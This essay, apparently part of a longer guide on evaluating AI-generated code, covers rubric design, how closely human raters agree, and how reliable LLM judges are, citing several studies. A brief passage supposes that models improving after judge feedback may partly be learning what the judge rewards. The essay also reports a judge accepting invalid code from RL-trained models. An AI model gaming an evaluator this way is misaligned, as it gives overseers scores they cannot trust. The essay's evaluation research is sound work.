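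With a gate, code has to work before its quality counts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, use a scale of this kind:

| Score | Work the code still needs |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 4 | Minor changes to improve its quality |
| 3 | Major changes to improve its quality |
| 2 | Minor changes to make it work |
| 1 | Major changes to make it work |
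| 0 | Rewriting it would be more efficient |

A minor change, such as adding a boundary check, is local and leaves the program's structure alone. Answer C, the version of `first_repeat` that crashes on an empty list, needs only such a check, so it scores 2. Answer B, which is slow and undocumented but always right, scores at least 3. Even with better documentation, C could not score above B.

Wang and colleagues describe the score as the effort needed to make code ready for use, but the gate can give a lower score to code that is quicker to finish. C scores lower than B, yet it needs only one extra check, while B needs a different method and a docstring. The score also depends on what counts as working. Wang and colleagues include efficiency, so if the request mentions lists of a million values, B needs a major change to work and drops to 1.

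A weighted sum gives each property a share of the total. In the rubric from *LLM-Based Rubric Grading for Programming Assignments* (2026), correctness counts for 60%, maintainability for 20%, and readability and documentation for 10% each. Graders mark every item from 0 to 5. Here are some plausible marks for the four versions of `first_repeat`, with one mark per heading:

| Answer | Correctness (60%) | Maintainability (20%) | Readability (10%) | Documentation (10%) | Total out of 100 |
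|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 84 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 88 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 30 |

C scores 12 points lower than B because it crashes, but 16 points higher for documentation, maintainability and readability, so it ranks above B. D returns None for every list but still gets 30 points for tidy code. Weighting correctness more heavily would help, but with these marks it would need more than two thirds of the total weight for B to overtake C.

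A single heading can also combine different criteria. In the same rubric, "correctness" includes whether the student made independent design choices and followed the file-naming instructions, so a program that works perfectly can still lose marks for correctness. The documentation scale gives 0 for no comments and 1 for "misleading or unnecessary comments", so adding a false docstring to D would raise its score by two points.

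Separate scores avoid these trade-offs. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for code completion, reports how often each model's code passes the tests, how closely it resembles a reference solution, and how an LLM judge rates its relevance and helpfulness. Separate scores don't produce a single ranking, so anyone choosing a model must still decide how much each score matters. But unlike the benchmark's designers, they know what they need the code for.

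Evaluators can also make a gate less strict so that failing one part of a task doesn't lower the grade for another. In the benchmark SWE-Cycle, a model writes both a fix and the tests for it, and poor tests could make a good fix look bad. Guan and colleagues therefore have their LLM judge repair poor tests, using the official tests as a guide, before it runs them on the fix.

For a team that already uses three levels, the easiest improvement is to have reviewers give a reason whenever they choose "passable". METR similarly asked maintainers for their main reason for rejecting each patch.

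### How much is a passable answer worth?

Evaluators often turn labels into numbers so that they can average them. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model X gets 50 correct and 50 wrong. Model Y gets 20 correct, 70 passable and 10 wrong. Which model is better depends on how the evaluator treats the passable answers:

| Treatment | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct = 2, passable = 1, wrong = 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Y |
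| Correct = 1, passable = 0.25, wrong = 0 | 0.50 | 0.375 | X |
| Passable counts as correct | 50% | 90% | Y |
| Passable counts as wrong | 50% | 20% | X |

If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and a passable answer *w*, then X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.2 + 0.7*w*. Y leads whenever *w* is more than 3/7 (about 0.43). The 2/1/0 scale sets *w* at 0.5, just above that threshold. But the labels only rank the answers, so they don't justify choosing one half over one quarter.

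The right weight *w* for a passable answer, relative to a correct one, depends on the user. If a correct answer saves a programmer an hour and a passable one takes 20 minutes to repair, the passable answer saves 40 minutes and *w* is about 0.67. For someone who can't program, an answer that needs repair may be worth nothing.

Dinella, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *RubberDuckBench*, give a real example of such a reversal. They graded 20 models' answers to 15 questions about existing code, using rubrics that allow partial credit, and published both the average score and the number of perfect answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier. These are four of them:

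| Model | Rank by average score | Average score | Perfect answers out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 68.5% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20 | 8 | 63.6% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 61.7% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70 | 14 | 56.4% | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranks five places above Llama 3.3 by average score but has no perfect answers, while Llama has two. A difference of two answers in 15 could easily be chance, so the table doesn't prove that Llama is more likely to give a perfect answer. But a reader who looked at only one of the two columns could get a different impression of the models depending on which one it was.

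An average also doesn't show how the grades are spread. In *Out of the BLEU* (2022), programmers graded short pieces of Python from 0 to 4, on the scale that *ICE-Score* later used for usefulness. OpenAI's 2021 Codex model averaged 59.9 when the grades were converted to a scale of 0 to 100. A model could get about the same score if it solved 60% of the problems perfectly and wrote nonsense for the rest, or if nearly all its answers needed some repair.

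The remedy is to publish the full distribution, which is 50/0/50 for X and 20/70/10 for Y. Readers can then apply their own weights and check whether the choice of weight changes the ranking. If one model has more correct answers than another and also more answers that are at least passable, it leads for every value of *w* from 0 to 1. Neither X nor Y leads for every *w*, because X has more correct answers and Y has more that are at least passable.

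### Measuring disagreement

Even with a sensible set of weights, the labels themselves may be unreliable. The usual check is to have two people grade the same answers independently. Suppose they grade 100 answers and get these results, which are invented:

| | Rater 2: correct | Rater 2: passable | Rater 2: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: correct | 45 | 8 | 1 | 54 |
| Rater 1: passable | 7 | 10 | 4 | 21 |
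| Rater 1: wrong | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 52 | 23 | 25 | 100 |

The two raters chose the same label for 75 of the 100 answers (45 + 10 + 20), a raw agreement of 75%. Some of that could be chance. Rater 1 called 54% of the answers correct and rater 2 called 52% correct. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen "correct" for 0.54 × 0.52, or 28.1%, of the answers. The same calculation gives 4.8% for "passable" and 6.3% for "wrong", so they would have agreed on 39.2% by chance.

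Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.75 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, even though confusing correct code with wrong code is worse than confusing correct with passable. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

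weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty) / (penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is 1 if the raters are one level apart and 2 if they are two apart. The raters are one level apart on 24 answers and two levels apart on one, so the total penalty is 26. The total expected by chance is 87.3, so weighted kappa is 0.70. Quadratic weights raise the penalty for two levels to 4. The total is then 28, compared with 140.3 expected by chance, and weighted kappa is 0.80. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) uses quadratic weights for its three-point scale.

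The same table can therefore give 0.59, 0.70 or 0.80, and two published kappas are comparable only if the researchers used the same version.

None of these figures shows where the raters disagree. To find out, an evaluator can calculate the agreement for each level by doubling the number of answers that both raters put there and dividing by the sum of the two raters' totals for that level. Agreement is 85% (90/106) for "correct", 80% (40/50) for "wrong", and only 45% (20/44) for "passable". Of the 21 answers that rater 1 called passable, rater 2 gave the same grade to 10.

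However, the two raters' totals are almost identical, at 54/21/25 and 52/23/25. So either rater's totals could fairly describe the model as a whole, but a user would learn very little from a "passable" on any particular answer.

Merging two levels makes agreement look better. The raters agree on 90% of the answers if passable counts as correct and on 84% if it counts as wrong. Some of the apparent reliability of two-level grading comes from removing a boundary that people find difficult to judge.

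Kappa can be low even when graders agree on most labels, if one label dominates. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels, but kappa was only 0.067. Nearly all the labels were "correct", so the experts would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance. The researchers also report a version of kappa that adjusts for lopsided labels. Evaluators of strong coding models are likely to have the same problem, because when a model gets 95% of its answers right, graders can't agree much more often than they would by chance.

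### How closely do people agree about code?

The published figures for code range from almost no agreement to perfect agreement.

In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) had 35 professional developers label 189 patches from program repair tools. Five developers compared each patch with the human fix and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the two did the same thing. All five agreed on 62.4% of the patches. Agreement was more common on patches judged incorrect. Leaving aside the "I don't know" answers, nobody disagreed with the majority on 132 of the 152 patches that a majority called incorrect, compared with 23 of the 35 that a majority called correct.

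In *Decided or Open?* (2026), two annotators also compared patches with the human fix, but under a stricter rule. They counted a patch as correct only if it behaved like the fix on every input that could reach the code. They worked separately and agreed on all 104 patches.

Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, studied a much more open-ended task. They had 28 computer science students, most with no grading experience, grade predator-prey simulations that first-year students had written in Java. Groups of four graded the same 40 programs, giving each separate letter grades for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation.

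| Study | What people graded | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decided or Open?* | Patches, by one strict rule | Raw agreement | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Programs, from 0 to 5 by repair needed | Cohen's kappa | 0.97 |
| Kumarappan and colleagues | Completions, from 0 to 5 for relevance and helpfulness | Intraclass correlation | 0.76 |
| Le and colleagues | Patches: correct, incorrect or unknown | Average kappa between pairs | 0.69 |
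| Messer and colleagues | Student programs, for correctness | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 |
| Messer and colleagues | Student programs, for readability | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 |

Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation, like kappa, equal 1 when agreement is perfect, but they aren't interchangeable with it. Messer and colleagues' graders also gave mostly high grades, which lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa. On a measure less sensitive to this, the graders' agreement about correctness was 0.63, still below the 0.667 that Messer and colleagues required for even tentative conclusions.

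People grading a model's code from scratch would probably agree less than the raters behind the 0.97 figure. Wang and colleagues made most of their programs by damaging good ones, for example by swapping a plus for a minus. The raters saw the test results, a comparison with the undamaged version and a list of the kinds of damage, so they mainly had to judge whether the repair was minor or major.

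Graders also disagree with their own earlier grades. Messer and colleagues included one program in both halves of the work, and 22 of the 28 graders didn't notice. Only one of the 22 gave it the same four grades both times. The correctness grade changed by an average of 1.8 steps, where going from B to B+ is one step. A three-level scale leaves less room for inconsistency but doesn't prevent it. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters scored answers 0, 0.5 or 1, and when five questions came up again, they gave the same score 82% of the time.

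An evaluator can measure how consistently each rater grades by repeating a few answers without telling the raters. A second look may also remove some careless errors. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look again at the patches they had labeled, without mentioning the disagreement. Eight replied, and five of them changed their label to match the majority.

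More raters help too. *Out of the BLEU* cites an estimate that each piece of code needs at least 15 human grades to be scored reliably. The researchers had only about four and a half per piece, so they compared whole models instead of relying on grades for individual answers.

### Level descriptions that overlap

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the levels. Messer and colleagues' rubric is clear about the best and worst programs but vague about those in between. For correctness, a D means the application "functions incorrectly on some inputs/actions", and a C means it "functions correctly on the majority". Answer C fits both descriptions because it gives the right result for every list except an empty one. The graders were least consistent about the middle grades, from C- to B+, and most consistent about F and D-.

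Words such as "somewhat", "minor" and "mostly" invite each rater to set their own boundary. A better description names something the rater can check. Wang and colleagues do this when they define a minor change as one that keeps the program's structure. For a small task such as `first_repeat`, a three-level rubric might read:

- Correct: the code gives the right result on every input the request allows, within any time limit it sets.
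- Passable: the code is wrong on some inputs, but changing a few lines without changing the method would fix it.
- Wrong: anything else.

By this rubric, A and B are correct, C is passable and D is wrong. B's slowness and missing docstring go into separate scores, unless the request sets a time limit that B can't meet.

Precise rules don't suit every task. Messer and colleagues point out that a more explicit rubric would have required a less creative assignment. Annotators can also agree very closely when applying a rule that measures the wrong thing. Under the rule in *Decided or Open?*, they would have to reject a patch that behaved differently from the human fix on some unimportant input, even if the project's maintainers would have been happy with it.

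Raters also need practice with the rubric. Messer and colleagues describe a study by Willey and Gardner in which tutors on an engineering course graded two assignments from previous years and discussed their grades. The tutors' grades varied less as a result. For a coding rubric, the most useful practice examples would be answers close to the boundaries between levels, like C.

### What raters know before they judge

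Knowing that code has passed its tests gives a reviewer good evidence that it works, but may also make the code seem more readable. No experiment seems to have tested this by showing the test results to some reviewers and hiding them from others.

The nearest evidence comes from *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 43 students to work out what three Java functions did and then rate how hard each was to understand, from 0 to 10. Beside the code, they showed a made-up score that they presented as an expert measure of difficulty. One group always saw a 4 and the other always saw an 8.

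The students who saw a 4 gave the three functions a combined difficulty of 15.4 out of 30, while those who saw an 8 gave the same functions 20.8. Both groups did equally well on questions about what the code did, so the number changed the students' opinions without measurably affecting their understanding.

A real test result should influence a rater's judgment of correctness but not of variable names. An evaluator can therefore have raters grade readability and documentation first, then show them the test results and have them grade correctness.

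The effect of showing raters a reference solution is also unmeasured, because all of Le and colleagues' developers saw the human fix and there was no comparison group. A reference can help a rater notice a missing case, but it can also turn one programmer's choice into a requirement, as happens with tests. One of the developers who kept a dissenting label had objected to a minor difference from the human fix that others might have ignored. Evaluators can guard against this by asking raters to name an input or stated requirement on which the answer fails before they mark it down for being different.

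The evidence about the effect of the author's identity is better. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly described the author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. Engineers rated the code lower on quality, readability and security when the author was described as junior. The effect was small, roughly 0.15 standard deviations for the three ratings combined. The AI label had no detectable effect.

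That second result may not hold elsewhere. Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite a study of a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if the engineers had used AI, and the penalty came entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. The Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message above the code. And the label described a person who had used AI as a tool, whereas a benchmark grades code that a model wrote alone. In an older study that Butler and colleagues cite, engineers rejected patches more often if the patches were labeled as coming from a machine.

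In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many reviewers said they treat pull requests from people and from AI the same way, while others described differences.

People who build a system may be too generous when they grade its output. Le and colleagues compared the majority labels of the developers in their study with labels published by researchers who had built some of the repair tools. The two sets of labels matched for 89% of the patches. But of the 43 patches that the tool builders had called correct, the developers called ten incorrect. The developers called only two patches correct that the tool builders had called incorrect.

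The simplest protection is to hide who or what wrote the code. The programmers who graded answers for *Out of the BLEU* didn't know where each one came from, and the researchers mixed human solutions in with the models' code. Hiding the source can work because developers may not recognise a model's code unless someone tells them, as *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) found. That finding is two years old, and a rater who knows a current model's coding style might still guess the source.

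### Reading without running the code

Raters who only read code can miss faults that would be obvious if they ran it. According to *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), a model's code can look correct at first glance and mislead the reader, depending on the code's complexity and the reader's experience.

One of the programs in Messer and colleagues' study received two Fs, an A and an A+ for correctness. It didn't compile because the researchers had accidentally added extra files while removing the students' names. They told the graders to delete the files and grade the program again, but apparently not everyone did, so the four graders may have been judging different versions of the program.

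Some reviewers don't read very closely either. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none even on code with deliberate bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment.

Running tests can correct some of these mistakes. Le and colleagues used two tools to generate extra tests, which exposed 51 incorrect patches. The tool builders had called one of these correct and been undecided about three others. But the developers' majority labels had already identified all 51, and 101 more that the tests missed. So for small patches with a human fix to compare against, several careful readers did better than automatically generated tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out, though, that the developers didn't maintain the projects, so even a unanimous label can't settle what the maintainers intended.

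Experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Messer and colleagues' study, graders with up to a year's experience agreed with one another no better than beginners did. Graders with more experience appeared more consistent with themselves, but there were too few to be sure. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, senior reviewers marked down supposedly junior authors about as much as other reviewers did. Skill probably matters more for noticing a bug than for agreeing on how serious it is.

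### When three levels are worth having

Three levels are quick to learn and apply, and a rater doesn't have to decide whether an answer deserves 6 or 7 out of 10. Messer and colleagues mention that Decker and colleagues proposed coarser scales for programming courses, to speed up grading and reduce disputes over exact marks. None of these studies timed three levels against a longer scale, so we don't know how much time three levels save.

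The stronger argument is that a two-level score treats near misses and complete failures alike. *Out of the BLEU* gives the example of a request to remove the None values from a Python dictionary, which stores values under names. One answer is essentially this:

```python
dict((k, v) for k, v in d.items() if v)
```

One answer filters the dictionary's values with `if v`, which removes the Nones but also removes zeros and empty strings. Changing `if v` to `if v is not None` fixes it. Another answer, `list(d.values())`, returns every value, including the Nones. Both fail the tests, but a programmer could use the first after a few seconds' work. Participants in Dibia and colleagues' study made the same distinction, rating some failing answers as useful and others as not.

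Whether this distinction matters depends on how the code will be used. If a programmer will check and repair every answer, a model like Y, whose answers are usable nine times out of ten, may save more time than X. If the code will run unchecked, an answer that needs even a small repair is a failure, so the evaluator doesn't need the middle level.

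## Can a language model apply the rubric instead?

An LLM judge can apply a rubric to thousands of answers, including criteria that unit tests can't check. In the studies so far, judges have been fairly good at separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones but much worse at deciding how much repair an answer needs.

Most of the judges in these studies are models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did well at the related task of spotting overly strict tests.

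### What the judge sees and returns

To grade `first_repeat`, an evaluator might send a judge model the request, answer C and a three-level rubric, and ask for a label with a short explanation. A program then extracts the label from the reply. The evaluator can also include a reference solution or test results, or tell the judge to reason step by step before choosing a label. Some evaluators instead show the judge two answers and ask which is better.

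A judge may give the same code different grades on different runs, so some evaluators run it more than once. The judge in *Trace2Eval* (Shi et al.) grades each program three times. If the grades are 2, 2 and 1, the program's score is their average, 1.67, and its label is the nearest whole number, 2.

According to *Bias in the Loop* (2026), earlier research found that language-model judges can match human preferences on average, but that their decisions vary with the model, task format and prompt design. A judge's accuracy figure therefore applies only to the model, prompt and kind of task used to measure it.

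### Acceptable or not

Shah and colleagues tested judges on 136 answers that models had written to *StackEval* questions. Experts compared each answer with the one that Stack Overflow's users had accepted, and scored it on the benchmark's four levels. Six models of the time then scored the same answers. The table gives the percentage of answers on which three of them agreed with the experts about whether the answer was acceptable:

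| Judge | Question and answer only | With step-by-step reasoning | With the accepted answer | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3% | 73.9% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 74.9% |

Seeing the accepted answer helped all six judges, while step-by-step reasoning alone made four of them less accurate. The experts had also used the accepted answer, so a judge without it had less information than they did. The gains are small in absolute terms. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 78.3% to 84.4% is about eight answers out of 136.

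These percentages don't reveal how well the judges used the four levels, because a judge that confused "optimal" with "acceptable" still counted as right.

Agreement also varies by task. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored 450 answers by hand on three tasks: translating code between programming languages, writing code from a description, and summarising code in words. The best judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.81 for translation and 0.69 for writing code. The researchers call both results near-human, but don't say the same about summaries.

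The 0.69 is only slightly higher than the 0.65 that ChrF++ reached on the same task, and ChrF++ only measures how many short sequences of characters and words an answer shares with the reference solution. ChrF++ did much worse on translation, at 0.34.

### Better at ranking than at assigning levels

A judge can put answers in the right order and still give them the wrong grades. Suppose an expert gives the four versions of `first_repeat` scores of 5, 3, 2 and 0, and a judge gives them 4, 2, 1 and 0. The order is the same, but an evaluator who uses the judge's scores and accepts everything that scores 3 or more will reject B, which works.

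Wang and colleagues, whose 0-to-5 scale grades code by the repair it needs, found this problem in practice. They asked two 2025 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade 1,632 programs that an expert had scored from 1 to 5. Each model used three methods. *ICE-Score* uses a single prompt, CodeJudge lists the code's faults before scoring it, and CodeVisionary investigates with tools and then has several judges discuss the score.

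| Method | Model | Rank correlation with the expert | Krippendorff's alpha | Average score (expert: 2.94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ICE-Score* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 2.36 |
| CodeJudge | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.71 |
| CodeVisionary | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1.58 |
| *ICE-Score* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| CodeJudge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | −0.09 | 1.39 |
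| CodeVisionary | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.74 |

The rank correlation depends only on the order of the programs, while alpha also requires the scores to match. CodeVisionary with DeepSeek ranked the programs best, but its scores were 1.4 points too low on average.

All six combinations gave scores that were too low. Wang and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful encourages them to report faults instead of confirming that code is fine. Judges can also be too generous, as Memon and Mohamed found when GPT-4 graded poor student code. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias by having people grade a sample of the same answers. If the judge is always a point too low, the evaluator can lower the boundaries between levels by a point. This won't fix answers the judge put in the wrong order, and a rank correlation below 0.5 means there are many of those.

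Wang and colleagues also split the scale into four yes-or-no decisions. They scored each decision with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guesses.

| Decision | Judges' results |
|---|---|
| Would it be easier to rewrite the code from scratch? | Mostly above 0.75 |
| Does the code do what the task requires? | 0.35 to 0.40 with *ICE-Score* |
| Is working code ready to use, with no quality problems? | 0.05 to 0.15 |
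| Does the code need major changes rather than minor ones? | Below 0.10 |

The first decision was easy because those programs were answers to unrelated problems. The last decision matters most if "passable" means that changing a few lines would fix the code. The judge then has to tell a minor repair from a major one, and these judges did little better than guessing at that.

The comparison somewhat favours the expert, who could see how each program had been damaged, while the judges had to find the faults themselves. Measures of text similarity beat the judges at recognising high-quality code, scoring 0.25 to 0.33, probably because many of the flawed programs were altered copies of good ones. They would lose that advantage on code that a model wrote from scratch.

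### Code that only looks right

Kumarappan and colleagues found much closer agreement on short code completions. In *DevBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each completion for relevance and helpfulness, giving a total out of ten. The researchers adjusted its prompt using records of 10,000 completions that programmers had accepted, edited or rejected. They had three people score 450 other completions, and the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average human scores.

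In 50 of the 450 cases (11%), the judge's score differed from the human average by more than two points out of ten. Of the 31 completions it scored too high, 19 looked plausible but contained a small logical error, such as using the wrong variable, and 12 added code that the task didn't call for. Of the 19 it scored too low, 13 mostly had brief but accurate documentation, and six used an unusual but correct style.

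The judge also ranked models very differently from the tests:

| Model | Pass@1 | Judge's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |

Kumarappan and colleagues expected some difference between the judge's scores and the test results, because a completion can be relevant and helpful but fail a test. That can't easily explain Mistral Medium 3.5's results in C#. None of its C# completions passed the tests, and their average text similarity to the reference solutions was 0.00, which suggests that they were empty or unusable. Yet the judge gave them an average of 9.26. Either the judge was badly wrong, or it graded different text than the other measurements used.

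Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, describes a case where the judge's mistakes are easier to confirm. He studied a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and two versions of it with extra reinforcement learning, on 421 Python problems. When he generated a second set of answers from the saved models, more than 60% of the two trained versions' answers weren't valid Python, up from less than 1% in the first set. Nearly all the invalid answers from one trained version had a mismatched closing bracket, as in this line:

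```python
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

Python refuses to run a program that contains this line. The judge, a larger Qwen model from 2024, read each answer alongside the problem and a reference solution. For that trained version, it accepted 60.56% of the invalid answers, compared with 83.35% of the valid ones. These are the results for the second set of answers:

| Measure | Original model | Trained version |
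|---|---|---|
| Answers that are valid Python | 99.60% | 33.10% |
| Problems with at least one answer in 128 that the judge accepts | 97.15% | 96.44% |
| Same, counting only valid Python | 97.15% | 66.51% |
| Problems with at least one answer in 128 that passes the tests | 44.18% | 28.27% |

The judge scored the original model 16 points higher when each model had one attempt per problem, but its scores for the two models hardly differed with 128 attempts, which gave it 128 chances to pass a wrong solution to each problem.

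The gap between the judge's scores and the test results overstates the judge's errors. For 257 of the problems, the prompt didn't give the function name that the tests required, so the tests may have rejected many correct answers. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's pass@128 on those problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

This was one incident with an unknown cause and an old judge, so it doesn't tell us how often current judges accept invalid code. It does support Fetanat's recommendation to report the share of answers that pass a syntax check alongside every judge-based score. The check needs no tests and doesn't run the code, but it wouldn't catch answer C or answer D because both are valid Python.

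### Judges that run the code

A judge that can run code should be better at questions with a checkable answer, and Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this. CodeVisionary did 17% better than *ICE-Score* at deciding whether a program worked with DeepSeek, and 21% better with Gemini. But with both models, its scores agreed less closely with the expert's than *ICE-Score*'s did.

CodeVisionary's scores were also less stable. When Wang and colleagues graded the same programs five times with Gemini, the alpha between runs was 0.52 for CodeVisionary and 0.87 for *ICE-Score*. They attribute the difference to CodeVisionary's many steps, since small variations in planning and tool use can add up.

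In Shi and colleagues' judge, one agent reads the source code, and another runs the program, tries out its features and takes screenshots. The judge then uses this evidence to grade the program 0, 1 or 2 on each of the eleven dimensions. To check the judge's grades, two people with programming experience graded 56 programs independently, and a third reviewed their grades and set a final reference grade.

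The judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a grade should be above 0, compared with 92.9% for the two people. Shi and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace human graders. But if 93% of the reference grades were above 0, a judge that never gave a 0 would agree just as often.

Agreement on the exact grade, measured by Cohen's kappa, was much weaker:

| What they graded | Two people | Judge and people |
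|---|---|---|
| Whether the code runs | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Whether it does what the user asked | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Use of time and memory | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Effort to repair | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Weighted average of all eleven | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Even on whether the code runs, the judge agreed with people less than half as well as people agreed with each other, although it had evidence from running the program. On readability, people agreed with each other no better than chance, so the judge had no reliable human standard to match. The researchers revised the judge's instructions over several rounds to bring its grades closer to the reference, apparently using the same 56 programs, so its agreement on new programs could be lower.

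The judge's comments may be more useful than its grades. Shi and colleagues turned its criticisms into instructions and had each model revise its own work, which raised the average score by 10 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. Every combination improved less when the model got a second attempt with only the original request. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written the internal parts of a workflow application but left a placeholder for the user interface. After the feedback, it added working pages and forms. Repairs like this are real improvements, but the same judge scored both versions, so some of the average gain may come from models learning what the judge rewards.

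### What judges and developers prefer

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges could predict which of two answers a developer had chosen. The judges included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and several models trained specifically to grade. The test used at least 500 real choices from each of three settings: code completion, editing existing code, and chat.

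Most of the judges saw each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Some often switched to the other answer, which means they were responding to position. Mittal and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy, which would be 50% for guessing, on only the pairs for which the judge chose the same answer both times.

| Setting | Most accurate judge on consistent pairs | Accuracy on consistent pairs | Accuracy on all pairs |
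|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 32.0% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 24.4% |

The last column apparently counts a choice as wrong if it changes when the two answers swap places. If so, Atla Selene 1 gave a usable, consistent choice on only about 36% of the chat pairs. Wang, Guo and colleagues had also found that judges often contradicted themselves after such a swap. Evaluators who use comparisons should therefore run each one in both orders.

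People can't predict these choices perfectly either. On 30 examples per setting, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 83% of the time for completion, 67% for editing and 70% for chat. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that a judge with 70% accuracy on edits would be about as good as a group of people.

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare the answers in each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling. They then estimated how strongly each criterion influenced the developers' choices and each judge's. The influence of eight criteria differed significantly. For code completion, judges gave more weight to logical consistency than developers did, and less to clear, explicit code. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they preferred longer explanations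 than developers did and gave too little weight to solutions that used knowledge of the user's field.

In one completion task, the function had to count, for each day, how many days in a row a stock's price had been no higher than it was that day. One answer handled every day in the same loop, while the other set the first day's result separately and started the loop on the second day. The developer chose the second answer, which made the starting case explicit. Five of the eight judges that chose consistently preferred the first answer.

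A developer may have good reasons that a judge can't see, such as their team's conventions. The estimated weights also depend on how well a language model compared the answers, so they are better evidence of a general mismatch than of any criterion's exact importance.

### Rubrics written for one task

A general rubric leaves the judge to work out what "correct" or "minor flaw" means for each task. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges do better with a rubric written for the specific problem. For the problem of deciding whether two words are anagrams, the rubric lists several approaches and divides four marks among the steps of each. A student who counts letters, for example, gets one mark each for setting up the counts, adding the first word's letters, subtracting the second word's, and checking that every count ends at zero.

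The researchers had a group of models grade 150 answers to algorithm problems and combined their scores, mainly by majority vote. The correlation with human grades was 0.56 using a general rubric and 0.83 using problem-specific rubrics. But the specific rubric made no real difference on 80 answers to a Java exam, where the questions left students little choice of method. The correlation there was 0.900 with the specific rubric and 0.904 with the general one.

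The human graders had also used the specific rubrics, which probably explains some of the gain on the algorithm problems. A judge with the general rubric was applying a different standard from the graders whose grades it had to match. The result is still useful to an evaluator who wants a judge to follow a clear standard, but it isn't evidence that the standard is right.

Splitting a rubric into separate questions can make a judge too strict. On the Java exam, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.91 with the human grades when it saw the whole rubric at once. When it considered one item at a time, the correlation fell to 0.74, and its grades on the 35-mark exam averaged about 11.5 marks below the human ones. Pathak and colleagues found that the judge tended to give no marks for an item unless the code met it completely.

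Marks for individual steps can also add up to a high grade for code that doesn't run. One student's function received eight marks out of nine even though its first line tried to create a list in a way Java doesn't allow. That may be fair in an exam that tests understanding, and the researchers' system used a compiler to mark syntax separately. Someone grading a model's code would want the compiler's result to count for much more.

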